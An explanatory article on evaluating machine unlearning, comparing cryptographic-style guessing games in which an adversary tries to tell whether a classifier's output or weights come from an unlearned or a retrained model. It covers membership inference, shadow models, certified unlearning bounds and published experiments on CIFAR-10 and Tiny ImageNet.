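# Indistinguishability games for testing whether an unlearned model matches a retrained one

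## Unlearning, retraining and guessing games

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model. The obvious way to do this is to discard the model and train a new one without the data. Unlearning algorithms are meant to produce the same result with less computation, and researchers often test whether they do with a guessing game. One player, the challenger, secretly flips a coin to decide whether to show a second player, the adversary, the behaviour of a model that unlearned the data or of one that was never trained on it. The adversary then guesses which model it was. If no adversary can do better than chance, the two kinds of model are indistinguishable.

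### Why anyone removes data from a trained model

A model consists of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model performs well on its training examples. Deleting an example from storage afterwards does not change the weights. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that information about the example remains in the weights, and that someone who can only query the model can often recover some of it.

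Most early work on unlearning responded to the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Under Article 17, people can ask for the erasure of personal data that a company processed unlawfully, and a regulator can order erasure without a request. Velli (2024) notes that erasure may be technically complex for AI models. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a law firm's summary of an opinion by European regulators, lists possible penalties ranging from fines to erasure of the whole model. In draft guidelines on web scraping, the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026), conceded that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The board added that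 unlearning might one day replace retraining or output filters, if the algorithms can guarantee deletion.

Researchers have since found reasons for unlearning besides the legal one. Triantafillou and colleagues list work on removing copyrighted books, knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, and "poisoned" examples that an attacker planted in the training data to corrupt the model.

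The original model is trained on all the data. The forget set is the part of the data to be removed, and the retain set is everything else. An unlearning algorithm turns the original model into the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Retraining is the usual reference because nobody has to argue about what it leaves behind. The procedure never touches the original model or the forget set, so its result is independent of both by construction, as *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) observes. It also settles how much an unlearning algorithm should remove. Suppose the forget set contains a photograph of a cat. A retrained model will probably still recognise the cat, having seen plenty of others, and so the unlearned model should recognise it too. Triantafillou and colleagues put the point generally: the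 algorithm should take away only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. They use a measure from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman to make this precise for a single example:

memorisation of x = Pr[a model trained on all the data gives x its label] − Pr[a model trained on all the data except x gives x its label]

The difference between the two probabilities is close to zero for an ordinary cat image but large for one mislabelled as a chair, because a model will classify that image as a chair only if it trained on the wrong label.

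Retraining a large model is expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, and Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts today's most expensive runs at hundreds of millions. Retraining a model does cost less than developing it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments and other work that a retraining could skip. But deletion requests keep arriving, and a company that retrained for each one would pay for a final run every time.

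*Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out two opposing positions from an ICO consultation. Industry respondents mainly argued that retraining a model to erase personal data would be impractical or technically infeasible, and proposed output filters instead. Civil society groups replied that developers who cannot uphold people's rights are acting unlawfully, and named retraining as a remedy. The dispute matters little for a small model that trains in an hour, because its owner can retrain it.

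### One dataset, many retrained models

The phrase "the retrained model" is misleading because training involves chance. The weights start at random values, and the examples are usually processed in random order. Running the same training program twice on the same retain set therefore produces two different models. Retraining gives a distribution of models, and each run draws one model from it.

This rules out the simplest test, which is to check whether the unlearned model's weights are close to those of a retrained model. Hayes and colleagues give several reasons against it. Two models trained on identical data can end up with quite different weights. Reordering the units inside a neural network changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes, so a large distance may mean nothing. And nobody knows how small the distance would have to be to pass the test.

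An experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) shows how much a single answer can vary between runs. Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Overall accuracy varied little, averaging about 94.4% with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. But only 21,736 of the networks, or 36.2%, labelled image 776 of the test set correctly. None of the networks had trained on that image, so each is equivalent to a model retrained without it. Whether a retrained model recognises the image therefore depends on the run, and it does so in about 36 runs out of 100.

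Jordan counted right and wrong answers. A classifier also gives a confidence score, the probability it assigns to the correct label, and this too varies from run to run. The invented scores below are for one image in the forget set, with five runs of each procedure.

| Procedure (invented scores) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the image | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
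| Unlearning that suppresses the image | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Unlearning that always lands on the average | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Unlearning that scatters as retraining does | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

An observer who sees a score of 0.05 should bet on the algorithm that suppresses the image, since retraining rarely goes so low. That algorithm has made the image conspicuous by trying too hard to hide it. The algorithm that always lands on the average looks perfect if one compares averages only, yet it gives itself away as well: a score of 0.71 could hardly have come from it, and a score of almost exactly 0.40 is much more likely to be its work than the work of retraining. Only the algorithm in the last row leaves the observer with nothing to go on. Its scores do not equal the retrained scores run by run, and they need not. They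 have to look like draws from the same distribution. (Five runs would be far too few to establish that in practice.)

### Exact and inexact unlearning

Let A be the training algorithm, D the full dataset, F the forget set and U the unlearning algorithm. The strictest standard is exact unlearning, which requires that, for every D and every F, the models U produces from A(D) have the same distribution as the models A produces from D without F. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) gives a similar definition and notes that large models rarely meet it.

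Some schemes do achieve exact unlearning, by arranging the training in advance. Hayes and colleagues describe one by Bourtoule and colleagues, in which the developer splits the training data into shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. To delete data, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. This saves compute, but each shard must be large enough to train a decent model. If the forget set is spread over most of the shards, the compute needed approaches that of full retraining.

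A weaker standard allows the two distributions to differ by a bounded amount. The usual version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. For every set T of possible models it requires

Pr[unlearned model is in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in T] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. With ε and δ both zero the distributions are identical and unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no set of outcomes can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Algorithms with a proof that they meet such a bound go by the name of certified unlearning. Most of the proofs, Sarmasarkar and colleagues note, assume a convex training problem, one whose error surface is shaped like a single bowl. Deep neural networks do not satisfy this, and only a handful of recent methods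 do without it.

Hayes and colleagues use the term "inexact unlearning" for the remaining methods, which change the original model with little computation and come with no formal guarantee. One method continues training on the retain set alone, in the hope that the forget set's influence will fade. Gradient ascent runs the usual training step in reverse on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at those examples. An algorithm called SCRUB alternates between pushing the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeping them close to the original model's on the retain set. These methods are plausible, but without a formal guarantee, evidence that one worked has to come from experiment.

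An audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues suggests that the missing guarantee matters. Their auditor computes a lower bound on ε from a model's observed behaviour. The bounds were very small for certified algorithms but often above 50 for methods without guarantees. At ε = 50, the factor e^ε is greater than 10^21, so the inequality excludes practically nothing. Both kinds of algorithm faced a strong adversary, since the auditor had access to the starting weights and the order of the training data, which an outsider normally would not have.

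### Guessing as a test of secrecy

Such experiments use tools from privacy research, such as membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given data point was in its training set. This works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on than on new ones. In an experiment by Hayes and colleagues on image classifiers, such guesses were right more than 78% of the time before any unlearning.

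To learn what the two cases look like, the adversary trains its own models, called shadow models, using the same training algorithm as the model under test. It trains some with the data point and some without it. Because it knows which ones trained on the point, it can learn how the outputs differ. To test unlearning, it also runs the unlearning algorithm on the shadow models that trained on the point. The adversary needs only black-box access to the model under test, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights.

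The form of the test comes from cryptography and is older than machine unlearning. A challenger secretly flips a coin, encrypts the order "attack" if it lands heads or "retreat" if it lands tails, and gives the encrypted message to an adversary who knows that these are the only two possibilities. The coin flip is a single secret bit that determines which of two possible worlds the adversary is in, and the adversary has to guess which one. If the cipher replaces each letter with another letter, the adversary wins every round without decrypting anything, because "attack" has six letters and "retreat" has seven.

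The game defines security without listing everything a cipher must hide, such as a message's first letter, its length, its language, or whether the same message was sent yesterday. No such list would be complete, but any leak that helps tell the two messages apart also helps the adversary guess correctly. A cipher is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power can guess noticeably better than chance. This definition covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and it measures leakage by the adversary's advantage, a number that shows how far the guesses beat chance.

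The same reasoning applies to unlearning, where it is just as hard to say in advance what a trace of deleted data would look like. One world now holds an unlearned model and the other a retrained model. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the challenger trains the model and runs the unlearning algorithm, and the adversary tries to infer what happened to a particular data point. Hayes and colleagues observe that if the two distributions of models are identical, even the best possible adversary can only guess at random. A certified bound also limits every adversary. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no adversary can guess correctly between two equally likely worlds more than about 52.5% of the time. Inexact unlearning has no such bound, so finding out how well an adversary can do against it requires building an adversary and running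 the game.

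## The rules of the game, step by step

Naderloui and colleagues define three guessing games. The third, Game 3, measures how closely unlearning matches retraining, which they call efficacy. It has seven moves:

1. The challenger draws a training set from a larger population of data and trains the original model on it.
2. The adversary chooses a target set, the samples on which it wants to play.
3. The challenger unlearns the target samples that were in the training set, so these are the forget set.
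4. The challenger secretly flips a fair coin.
5. If the coin lands heads, the challenger picks one of the unlearned samples. If it lands tails, the challenger picks a held-out sample, one that was never in the training set.
6. On heads, the challenger runs the unlearned model on the sample. On tails, it runs the original model, which never trained on that sample. It gives the adversary the sample and the output without revealing which model produced it.
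7. The adversary guesses heads or tails, and wins if the guess is right.

Move 2 makes the test harder to pass. Models memorise some examples far more than others, so a test on random samples mostly covers data that was never at much risk. In *Rectifying Unlearning Efficacy and Privacy Evaluation* (2025), the slides for a talk on their paper, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues argue that testers should leave out the many well-protected samples and concentrate on the vulnerable ones.

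Other researchers give the adversary less control. Hayes and colleagues mention that the adversary could choose the training set and the forget set, but they let the challenger choose both because they want to test datasets from which a model can learn something useful. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) also don't let the adversary choose, because they study what a realistic attacker could find out, and such an attacker doesn't control what a company unlearns.

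The adversary may choose the target set, but it must not know which members were in the training data. Otherwise it could look up the sample in its own list and ignore the output.

### One round

Suppose the challenger draws 10,000 photographs at random from a pool of 20,000 and trains a classifier on them. The adversary picks 100 of the 20,000 photographs, choosing ones it expects to be hard to forget. Of these, 50 happen to be in the training set. The challenger unlearns those 50 and does nothing with the other 50, which are held-out samples.

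The coin lands heads. The challenger picks one of the unlearned photographs, a white cat in snow, and runs the unlearned model on it. The model's confidence in the label "cat" is 0.08, and the challenger sends the adversary the photograph and that number.

The adversary has prepared for this photograph with shadow models. Those that never trained on it mostly gave "cat" a confidence between 0.30 and 0.60, while those that trained on it and then unlearned it mostly gave between 0.02 and 0.15. A score of 0.08 fits the second group much better, so the adversary guesses heads and wins.

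If the coin had landed tails, the adversary would have received a different photograph and a different model's answer, perhaps a held-out picture of a fox and the original model's confidence of 0.41. If both groups of shadow models usually score that fox at around 0.4, the adversary can't use the score to tell which case it is in and has to guess. An adversary that ignores the output still wins half its rounds, so a single win means very little. The challenger has to repeat moves 4 to 7 many times, with many photographs, and count the adversary's wins.

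### What the coin changes

In Game 3, the coin changes both the sample and the model being queried, whereas in most games of this kind it changes only the sample. Those other games are based on a membership game by Yeom and colleagues, which *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy games, treats as the most common formal version of membership inference.

Hayes and colleagues adapt that game to unlearning. Their challenger trains a model, chooses a forget set, unlearns it, and then flips a coin to decide whether to draw a sample from the forget set or a fresh one from outside the training data. The adversary receives the sample and the unlearned model. It also knows the training algorithm, the unlearning algorithm and the population the data came from, and it may use all three to work out a rule for guessing the sample's source.

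In Naderloui and colleagues' Games 1 and 2, the coin flip also determines only the sample. Both games test for what the researchers call privacy leakage, where the model's behaviour reveals that a sample was once in the training data.

Some variants use several random choices, or a choice among more than two options. Sarmasarkar and colleagues divide some of the data into batches. The challenger trains on a randomly chosen half of the batches and then unlearns them, and it never uses the other half. The auditor uses the single unlearned model to tell which batches were unlearned and which were never used, and may abstain on those it is unsure about. In Fu and colleagues' game, the challenger chooses an unseen, an unlearned or a retained sample with equal probability, and the adversary receives outputs from both the original and the unlearned model.

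A game can also keep the sample fixed and change only the model. In one game from *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021), the challenger uses the same dataset and the same extra record in every round. It trains one model on the dataset and another on the dataset plus the record, and only the randomness of training differs between rounds. This game is common in audits of differentially private training because it isolates what one record adds to one dataset. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides audits in a similar way. A "fixed-data" audit uses the same forget set to compare the original model, which trained on it, with a retrained model, which did not. A "fixed-model" audit uses one model and compares samples it trained on with samples it did not.

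| Game | What the coin changes | Question the game answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | The sample | Does the unlearned model treat unlearned samples differently from held-out ones? |
| Naderloui and colleagues, Games 1 and 2 | The sample | Can an adversary tell that a sample was once in the training data? |
| Naderloui and colleagues, Game 3 | The sample and the model | Does the output for an unlearned sample look like that of a model that never trained on it? |
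| *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* | The model | How visible is the addition of this record to this dataset? |

The first and third questions sound alike, but an algorithm can pass one test and fail the other. Imagine an unlearning algorithm that throws the classifier away and substitutes one that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.10, whatever the picture. Unlearned photographs score 0.10 and so do held-out ones. No adversary can beat chance in the game of Hayes and colleagues, although the model is useless and nothing like a retrained one. (They would not call this good unlearning either, because they list accuracy as a separate requirement.)

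A milder case is more likely in practice. Suppose an algorithm, in trying to forget some cats, lowers the model's confidence in cats generally. The white cat in snow now scores 0.08, and a similar cat that the model never trained on scores 0.09, so an adversary can't tell unlearned cats from held-out cats. But a model that had never trained on the white cat would have given it about 0.40, and an adversary in Game 3 can exploit that difference. Naderloui and colleagues criticize earlier tests on these grounds. They argue that unlearning suppresses the model's outputs, which protects against membership inference but doesn't guarantee that anything was removed.

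### The test model

The slides define four distributions of models for any one sample. "In" contains the models that trained on the sample, and "Out" the models that did not. "Unlearn" contains the models that trained on the sample and then unlearned it. "Held-out" contains models that have been through unlearning but never trained on this sample. Privacy holds if Unlearn resembles Held-out, and unlearning is effective if Unlearn resembles Out.

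To measure the second resemblance, Naderloui and colleagues introduce what they call a hypothetical test model. It is a rule about which network answers:

test model(x) = unlearned model(x), if x is an unlearned sample
test model(x) = output of a model that never trained on x, otherwise

The two networks look like a single network to the adversary. In one experiment with Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the adversary faced 500 samples, 250 unlearned and 250 Out.

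The choice between Held-out and Out can be easy to overlook, even in careful work. Hayes and colleagues describe their subject as telling an unlearned model from a retrained one, and the attack they write down compares a sample's score after unlearning with its score in models retrained without it. In their main experiment on image classifiers, however, every model had been through unlearning. The reference scores for an image came from models that had never trained on that image but had unlearned 200 others, which in the slides' terms is a comparison with Held-out. The two comparisons agree if the algorithm changes the model's behaviour only on the images it is supposed to forget, but they can differ if it also disturbs similar images, as with the cats.

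### The original model answers on tails

On tails, Game 3 takes its output from the original model, which does not quite fit the game's purpose. The original model never trained on the target sample, so it belongs to Out as the slides define it. But unlike a retrained model, it did train on the forget set.

This approach is practical because the challenger has to train the original model anyway, so the tails answers require no extra training. A properly retrained model would require another training run for every forget set.

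Suppose the challenger unlearns by retraining from scratch. The adversary should have no advantage, because nothing could match retraining better. With the shortcut, however, the output comes from a model trained on the retain set if the coin lands heads, and from a model trained on the retain set plus the forget set if it lands tails. Any effect that the forget set has on samples outside it will help the adversary, and this advantage will count against the unlearning algorithm.

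Removing a small forget set scattered across the data should have only a tiny effect on a model's predictions for other images. Hayes and colleagues unlearned 200 images from training sets of 25,000, or 0.8% of the data. Training a classifier on 24,800 images instead of 25,000 will seldom visibly change its prediction for another image, and the ordinary variation between training runs would probably hide the difference. Naderloui and colleagues also unlearned less than 1% of the data in the Tiny ImageNet experiment.

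Large forget sets are harder for Game 3 to handle, and an entire class is the hardest. Chen and colleagues tested unlearning on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with forget sets of 5%, 10% and 50% of the training data, and also with one entire class. Suppose the forget set is every orchid in the training data, the target samples are all orchids, and the challenger retrains. On heads, the adversary sees the output of the retrained model, which has never trained on an orchid and gives the correct label a confidence of, say, 0.01. On tails, it sees the original model's output for a held-out orchid. The original model learned what orchids look like from hundreds of others, so its confidence is perhaps 0.80. The adversary therefore wins nearly every round, even though retraining is perfect unlearning.

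If the challenger does not unlearn at all, the original model scores an orchid it trained on at 0.97 on heads and a held-out orchid at 0.80 on tails. Because the two kinds of score overlap somewhat, the adversary wins only somewhat more than half the time, so doing nothing ranks as better unlearning than retraining under this game.

A small forget set does not guarantee safety, since an entire class of CIFAR-100 is only 1% of the training data. Safety depends on how much of the data resembling the target sample is forgotten. The 200 images Hayes and colleagues used all came from one class, and they made up 0.8% of the training set but about 8% of that class.

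Near-duplicates can cause the same trouble with only a few images. Suppose a photographer took ten almost identical frames of a bird, and nine are in the forget set while the tenth is held out. The original model has in effect memorised the tenth frame by training on the other nine, but a retrained model has not. Near-duplicates in the retain set don't cause this problem, because both models train on them.

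An experiment by Fu and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that the original and retrained models are not interchangeable. They ran a standard membership inference attack on retained samples, against both the original model and a model retrained without the forget set. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack classified 72.3% of the retained samples as training data with the original model and 83.4% with the retrained one. On CIFAR-10, the figure rose from 80.3% to 90.9%. These results show that removing data can change how a model behaves on the data that stays. Both models trained on the retained samples, so the results do not measure the error in Game 3, which concerns samples that neither model trained on.

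A simple fix is to use a model trained only on the retain set when the coin lands tails, though this requires a training run. I expect this to change the results little for small, scattered forget sets, but a good deal when the forget set consists of whole classes.

### Why chance must assign the samples

The coin changes both the sample and the model, so the adversary could learn about the coin from the sample itself as well as from the model's output. Only the output is supposed to help, but if unlearned and held-out samples differ visibly, the adversary can win without looking at the output.

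Hayes and colleagues drew both their unlearned and their held-out images from class 5 of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. If they had drawn the held-out images from all ten classes, an adversary could have guessed "unlearned" for every class 5 image and "held-out" for the rest. It would have been right every time on heads and nine times out of ten on tails, a success rate of 95% whatever the unlearning algorithm did. They also trained their 256 original models on random halves of the data, so that each image was in the training set of about 128 models and absent from the rest.

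Testers of large models often miss such differences. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) examines datasets for testing membership inference and finds that guessers with no knowledge of the model can beat chance on them. One reason is that the training data may stop at a certain date and the other samples come from after it, so the guesser only has to date the text. Another is that testers who collect a second dataset rarely repeat the original procedure exactly. Even if the two sets match on average, unusual samples may still be easy to tell apart, which matters for Game 3 because the adversary can choose them.

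A tester can check for this by playing the game with a model that has no information about the samples. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes such a check for models trained on tables of data. The auditor keeps the samples and their labels but replaces the model with a "blind" one trained on different data. Any success against the blind model must come from the samples, so only success beyond that level counts as evidence about the real model. In Game 3, the equivalent would be to use one unrelated model to answer for both heads and tails. If an adversary still wins 60% of its rounds, it is using information in the samples themselves.

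Random assignment prevents this problem. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) randomly split a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set that is the same size as the forget set and never used for training. They prove that no adversary has any advantage against retraining when its results are averaged over all possible splits. For example, an adversary might always guess "unlearned" when a photograph is blurry. For every split that puts a certain blurry photograph in the forget set, another split exchanges the forget set and the test set. The retrained model depends only on the retain set, which is the same in both splits, so the adversary makes the same guess about the photograph each time, and its correct guess in the first split is cancelled out by its wrong guess in the second. The paper also offers an approximation that takes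 less compute, called the swap test.

The proof applies to a game where the same model answers whether the coin lands heads or tails. It fails for Game 3 as printed, where the original model answers on tails, because that model is trained on the forget set and swapping the two sets therefore changes it. The proof would carry over to Game 3 if a retrained model answered on tails instead.

The need for random assignment also limits what a company can learn from its real deletion requests. People who ask for erasure are not a random sample of users, so comparing their data with data from new customers would mix the effect of unlearning with differences between the two groups. The company also cannot randomly split the requests into unlearned and held-out groups afterwards, because its model has already trained on all of them. It would have to train a fresh model on a random half of the data,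 unlearn that half, and hold out the other.

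## Why the adversary sees only one model's outputs

In each round of Game 3, the adversary receives one output from one model. It never sees any weights or has two models to compare. Naderloui and colleagues defend these limits on grounds of fairness. Another group has proposed a game without them, and its results show what each limit does.

### A game with all the models on the table

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, define a standard they call computational unlearning. Their game runs as follows:

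1. The challenger tells the adversary which training and unlearning algorithms it will use.
2. The adversary chooses the entire training set.
3. The challenger trains the original model and hands it over.
4. The adversary chooses the forget set.
5. The challenger produces the unlearned model, and separately trains a retrained model on the retain set.
6. The challenger flips a coin and hands over both models, in an order that depends on the coin.
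7. The adversary says which model is which.

The adversary receives the two models' weights in the white-box version, but in the black-box version it can only query the models, as often as its computing power allows. An algorithm passes if no efficient adversary can beat 50% accuracy by more than a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than any power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows. An adversary with the weights can also run queries, so an algorithm that fails the black-box version also fails the white-box version.

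Unlike the adversary in Game 3, this adversary has the original model and a second candidate to compare with the first. The second candidate makes the adversary's job somewhat easier, and access to the original model changes what the test measures.

### What a second candidate adds

Let P be the distribution of what the adversary observes from an unlearned model, and Q the distribution of what it observes from a retrained one. The total variation distance between them is

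TV = ½ × the sum of |P(o) − Q(o)| over all possible observations o

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. An adversary with a single observation does best by naming whichever distribution makes that observation likelier. Its success rate is then

best success from one draw = ½ + TV/2

Now give the adversary one draw from each distribution, in random order. It can always ignore the second draw, so it does at least as well as before. There is also a ceiling. Turning the order "P, then Q" into "Q, then P" takes two replacements, and each replacement moves the joint distribution by at most TV. The two orders are therefore at most 2TV apart, and so

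½ + TV/2 ≤ best success from an ordered pair ≤ ½ + TV

Suppose an unlearned model produces a or b with equal probability, and a retrained model produces b or c with equal probability. The total variation distance between them is ½. An adversary that sees one output knows which model produced it if the output is a or c, which happens half the time, and has to guess if it is b, so it succeeds 75% of the time. An adversary that sees one output from each model has to guess only if both are b, which happens a quarter of the time, so it succeeds 87.5% of the time.

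Seeing outputs from both models sometimes gives the adversary no advantage over seeing only one model's. Suppose the adversary learns only whether a model labels a photograph correctly, which unlearned models do 10% of the time and retrained models 40%. Its best success rate is 65% whether it sees the result from one model or from both.

| What the models produce | TV | One draw | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
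| Unlearned: a or b. Retrained: b or c | 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% |
| Correct label: 10% of unlearned models, 40% of retrained models | 0.3 | 65% | 65% |
| Identical distributions | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Showing the adversary a second model cannot expose an unlearning algorithm whose models have the same distribution as retrained ones. For other algorithms, it can raise the adversary's best possible success rate, so results from the two kinds of game are not directly comparable. If the best possible rate is 60% with both models, it is between about 55% and 60% with only one. Fairness is also a weak reason for withholding the second model, because blind guessing wins half the rounds in both games.

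### What the original model adds

The original model matters more. Suppose the unlearning algorithm is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. The adversary has the original model, the training set, the forget set and a description of the algorithm, so it can do the following:

1. It runs the unlearning algorithm on the original model. The result is exactly the unlearned model that the challenger produced.
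2. It compares this result with the two candidates.
3. If only one candidate matches, that candidate is the unlearned model.
4. If both match, the retrained model happens to be identical to the unlearned one, and the adversary guesses.

Let q be the probability that both candidates match. The adversary wins half the time when they do and every time when they don't, so it wins with probability (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2. Separate training runs practically never end with the same weights, so q is close to zero and the adversary wins nearly every round. It needs only query access, because it can compare the candidates' confidence scores on a few photographs.

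Brimhall and colleagues prove a version of this as a theorem. If training is random, no deterministic algorithm can achieve computational unlearning. They also prove that if training is deterministic, an unlearning algorithm can pass only by reproducing the retrained model exactly, because the adversary can retrain the model and look for the match. Exact unlearning is possible for a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which stores its training examples and labels a new one by looking at the most similar stored examples. Deleting an example leaves exactly the classifier that would have existed without it.

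The adversary can win even when the unlearned model contains no trace of the forgotten data. For example, if a company unlearns by retraining from scratch on the retain set, but always uses random seed 0, the algorithm is deterministic. The adversary can then run it with seed 0, find the matching model and win.

The sharding scheme of Bourtoule and colleagues also loses every round of the white-box game, even though its retraining is random and it is exact unlearning, with ε and δ both zero. If a company splits its data into ten shards and the forget set lies in one of them, nine of the ten component models keep their old weights, whereas a full retraining would replace all ten. An adversary with the original model only has to check whether nine components are unchanged.

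In these cases, the adversary detects that the model came from the original one. Almost any unlearning method that takes less computation than retraining produces such a model, because the purpose of unlearning is to reuse the work that went into the original.

### What happened in the experiments

Brimhall and colleagues also played the game with four unlearning methods on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. "Bad teacher" unlearning trains the model to respond to the forget set as a randomly initialised network would. Amnesiac unlearning tries to reverse the training steps that involved the forget set. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that carry the most information about the forget set. Certified deep unlearning, from *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), estimates the retrained model's weights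 and then adds random noise to them.

The adversary did not rerun any of these algorithms. It computed a score for each candidate and used a decision rule on the scores. One score came from a membership inference attack. The other measured how far a candidate's predictions on the forget set were from the original model's predictions on the same images, after the researchers had added a little noise to the images. For each image it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical:

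score of a candidate = sum over the forget set of KL(candidate's prediction ‖ original model's prediction)

Unlearned models were usually much closer to the original than retrained models were.

The researchers ran 128 trials for each method, with a new random forget set each time. The adversary succeeded more than 60% of the time at every forget set size, and more often with larger sets. When the forget set was an entire class of 5,000 images, it succeeded every time with both scores. In a separate experiment on certified deep unlearning, the researchers unlearned 1,000 random images and varied the standard deviation of the noise from 0.00001 to 0.1 in powers of ten. The adversary succeeded in 100% of trials at every noise level.

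A low divergence from the original model may show only that the unlearned model was derived from it. The membership score is better evidence of a fault in unlearning because it needs no comparison with the original. The three methods without guarantees tended to push this score below that of a retrained model, though selective synaptic dampening did not when the forget set had more than 30 images. Game 3 is designed to catch this over-suppression, which one model's outputs can reveal.

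### Why a certified bound doesn't stop this adversary

A certified method lost every trial, even though a certificate is supposed to limit every adversary, because the certificate covers only the distribution of the unlearned model. An adversary that also has the original model can use the relationship between the two models, which the certificate need not cover.

The clearest example comes from *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), where Guo, Goldstein and colleagues observe that differentially private training already satisfies their definition of certified removal, with a removal step that changes nothing. Such training limits any one example's effect on the distribution of models, so the original model is already hard to tell from one trained without the example. In Brimhall and colleagues' game, however, the unlearned model would be an exact copy of the original,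 so the adversary would pick it every time, however small ε was.

Guo and colleagues' own method for linear models has a similar gap. It adds a random term to the training objective and later removes an example with a single deterministic correction called a Newton step. The certificate depends on the random term to hide the small error that the correction leaves. Many unlearned models are possible from the point of view of someone who hasn't seen the original model, but someone who has seen it can rerun the Newton step and get the only possible one.

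The gap depends on where the algorithm adds noise. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) compares certified algorithms that add noise to the training objective, to the final weights or at each training step. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes adding noise to the weights after a Newton step as common practice. An adversary that reruns such an algorithm gets the same weights before noise is added but draws different noise, so it can't look for an exact match. In a convex problem, where training always reaches the same minimum, the certificate can then hold even against someone who knows the original model.

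Certified deep unlearning belongs to this group. Brimhall and colleagues list it as deterministic, but Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm ends by adding fresh Gaussian noise to the weights, so the theorem about deterministic algorithms doesn't apply to it and can't explain the 100% success rate. There are two other plausible explanations.

One is that the bound was extremely loose. Zhang and colleagues set the noise with the formula

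σ = (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where σ is the noise's standard deviation and Δ is a bound on the distance between the estimated weights and the retrained ones. The smallest Δ they report for a CIFAR-10 network is about 44. With δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the highest noise level in the experiment, the formula gives an ε of nearly 1,000. (The true value would be higher, because the formula needs extra noise once ε exceeds 1.) Brimhall and colleagues used a different network, so this is only a rough guide, but a certificate anywhere near that level excludes nothing. Zhang and colleagues themselves used ε = 1,000 in one experiment, and acknowledge that they could not make ε very small and keep the model useful.

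The other explanation is that the certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has received the same kind of noise. The retrained models in the game had no added noise, so at high noise levels the adversary could look for noise to tell the models apart. The divergence scores fit this explanation, since the unlearned model's score rose with the noise while the retrained model's did not depend on it. The two scores crossed at a noise level between 0.001 and 0.01, and the researchers expect the score to be less useful near the crossing.

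The experiment therefore shows that this method, at these settings, leaves unlearned models easy to recognise, but not that a tight certificate would fail against an adversary without the original model. Brimhall and colleagues suggest that certified removal with a tight enough bound may be a viable alternative in that case.

### Comparing a model before and after deletion

Some researchers give the adversary the original model to learn what a deletion reveals. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to study this. Its adversary queries a model on a person's record before and after an update, then combines the two sets of confidence scores by concatenating them or subtracting one from the other. A classifier trained on shadow models uses the result to predict whether the record was in the first model's training set but not the second's.

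The attack worked even when the company unlearned by retraining from scratch. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured its success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen deleted record above a randomly chosen record that was never in the training set, so 0.5 is chance. Against a logistic regression model trained on the Insta-NY dataset, the attack scored 0.983, while an ordinary membership inference attack on the original model alone scored 0.490. For a decision tree trained on Adult, a census-style dataset, the figures were 0.882 and 0.497.

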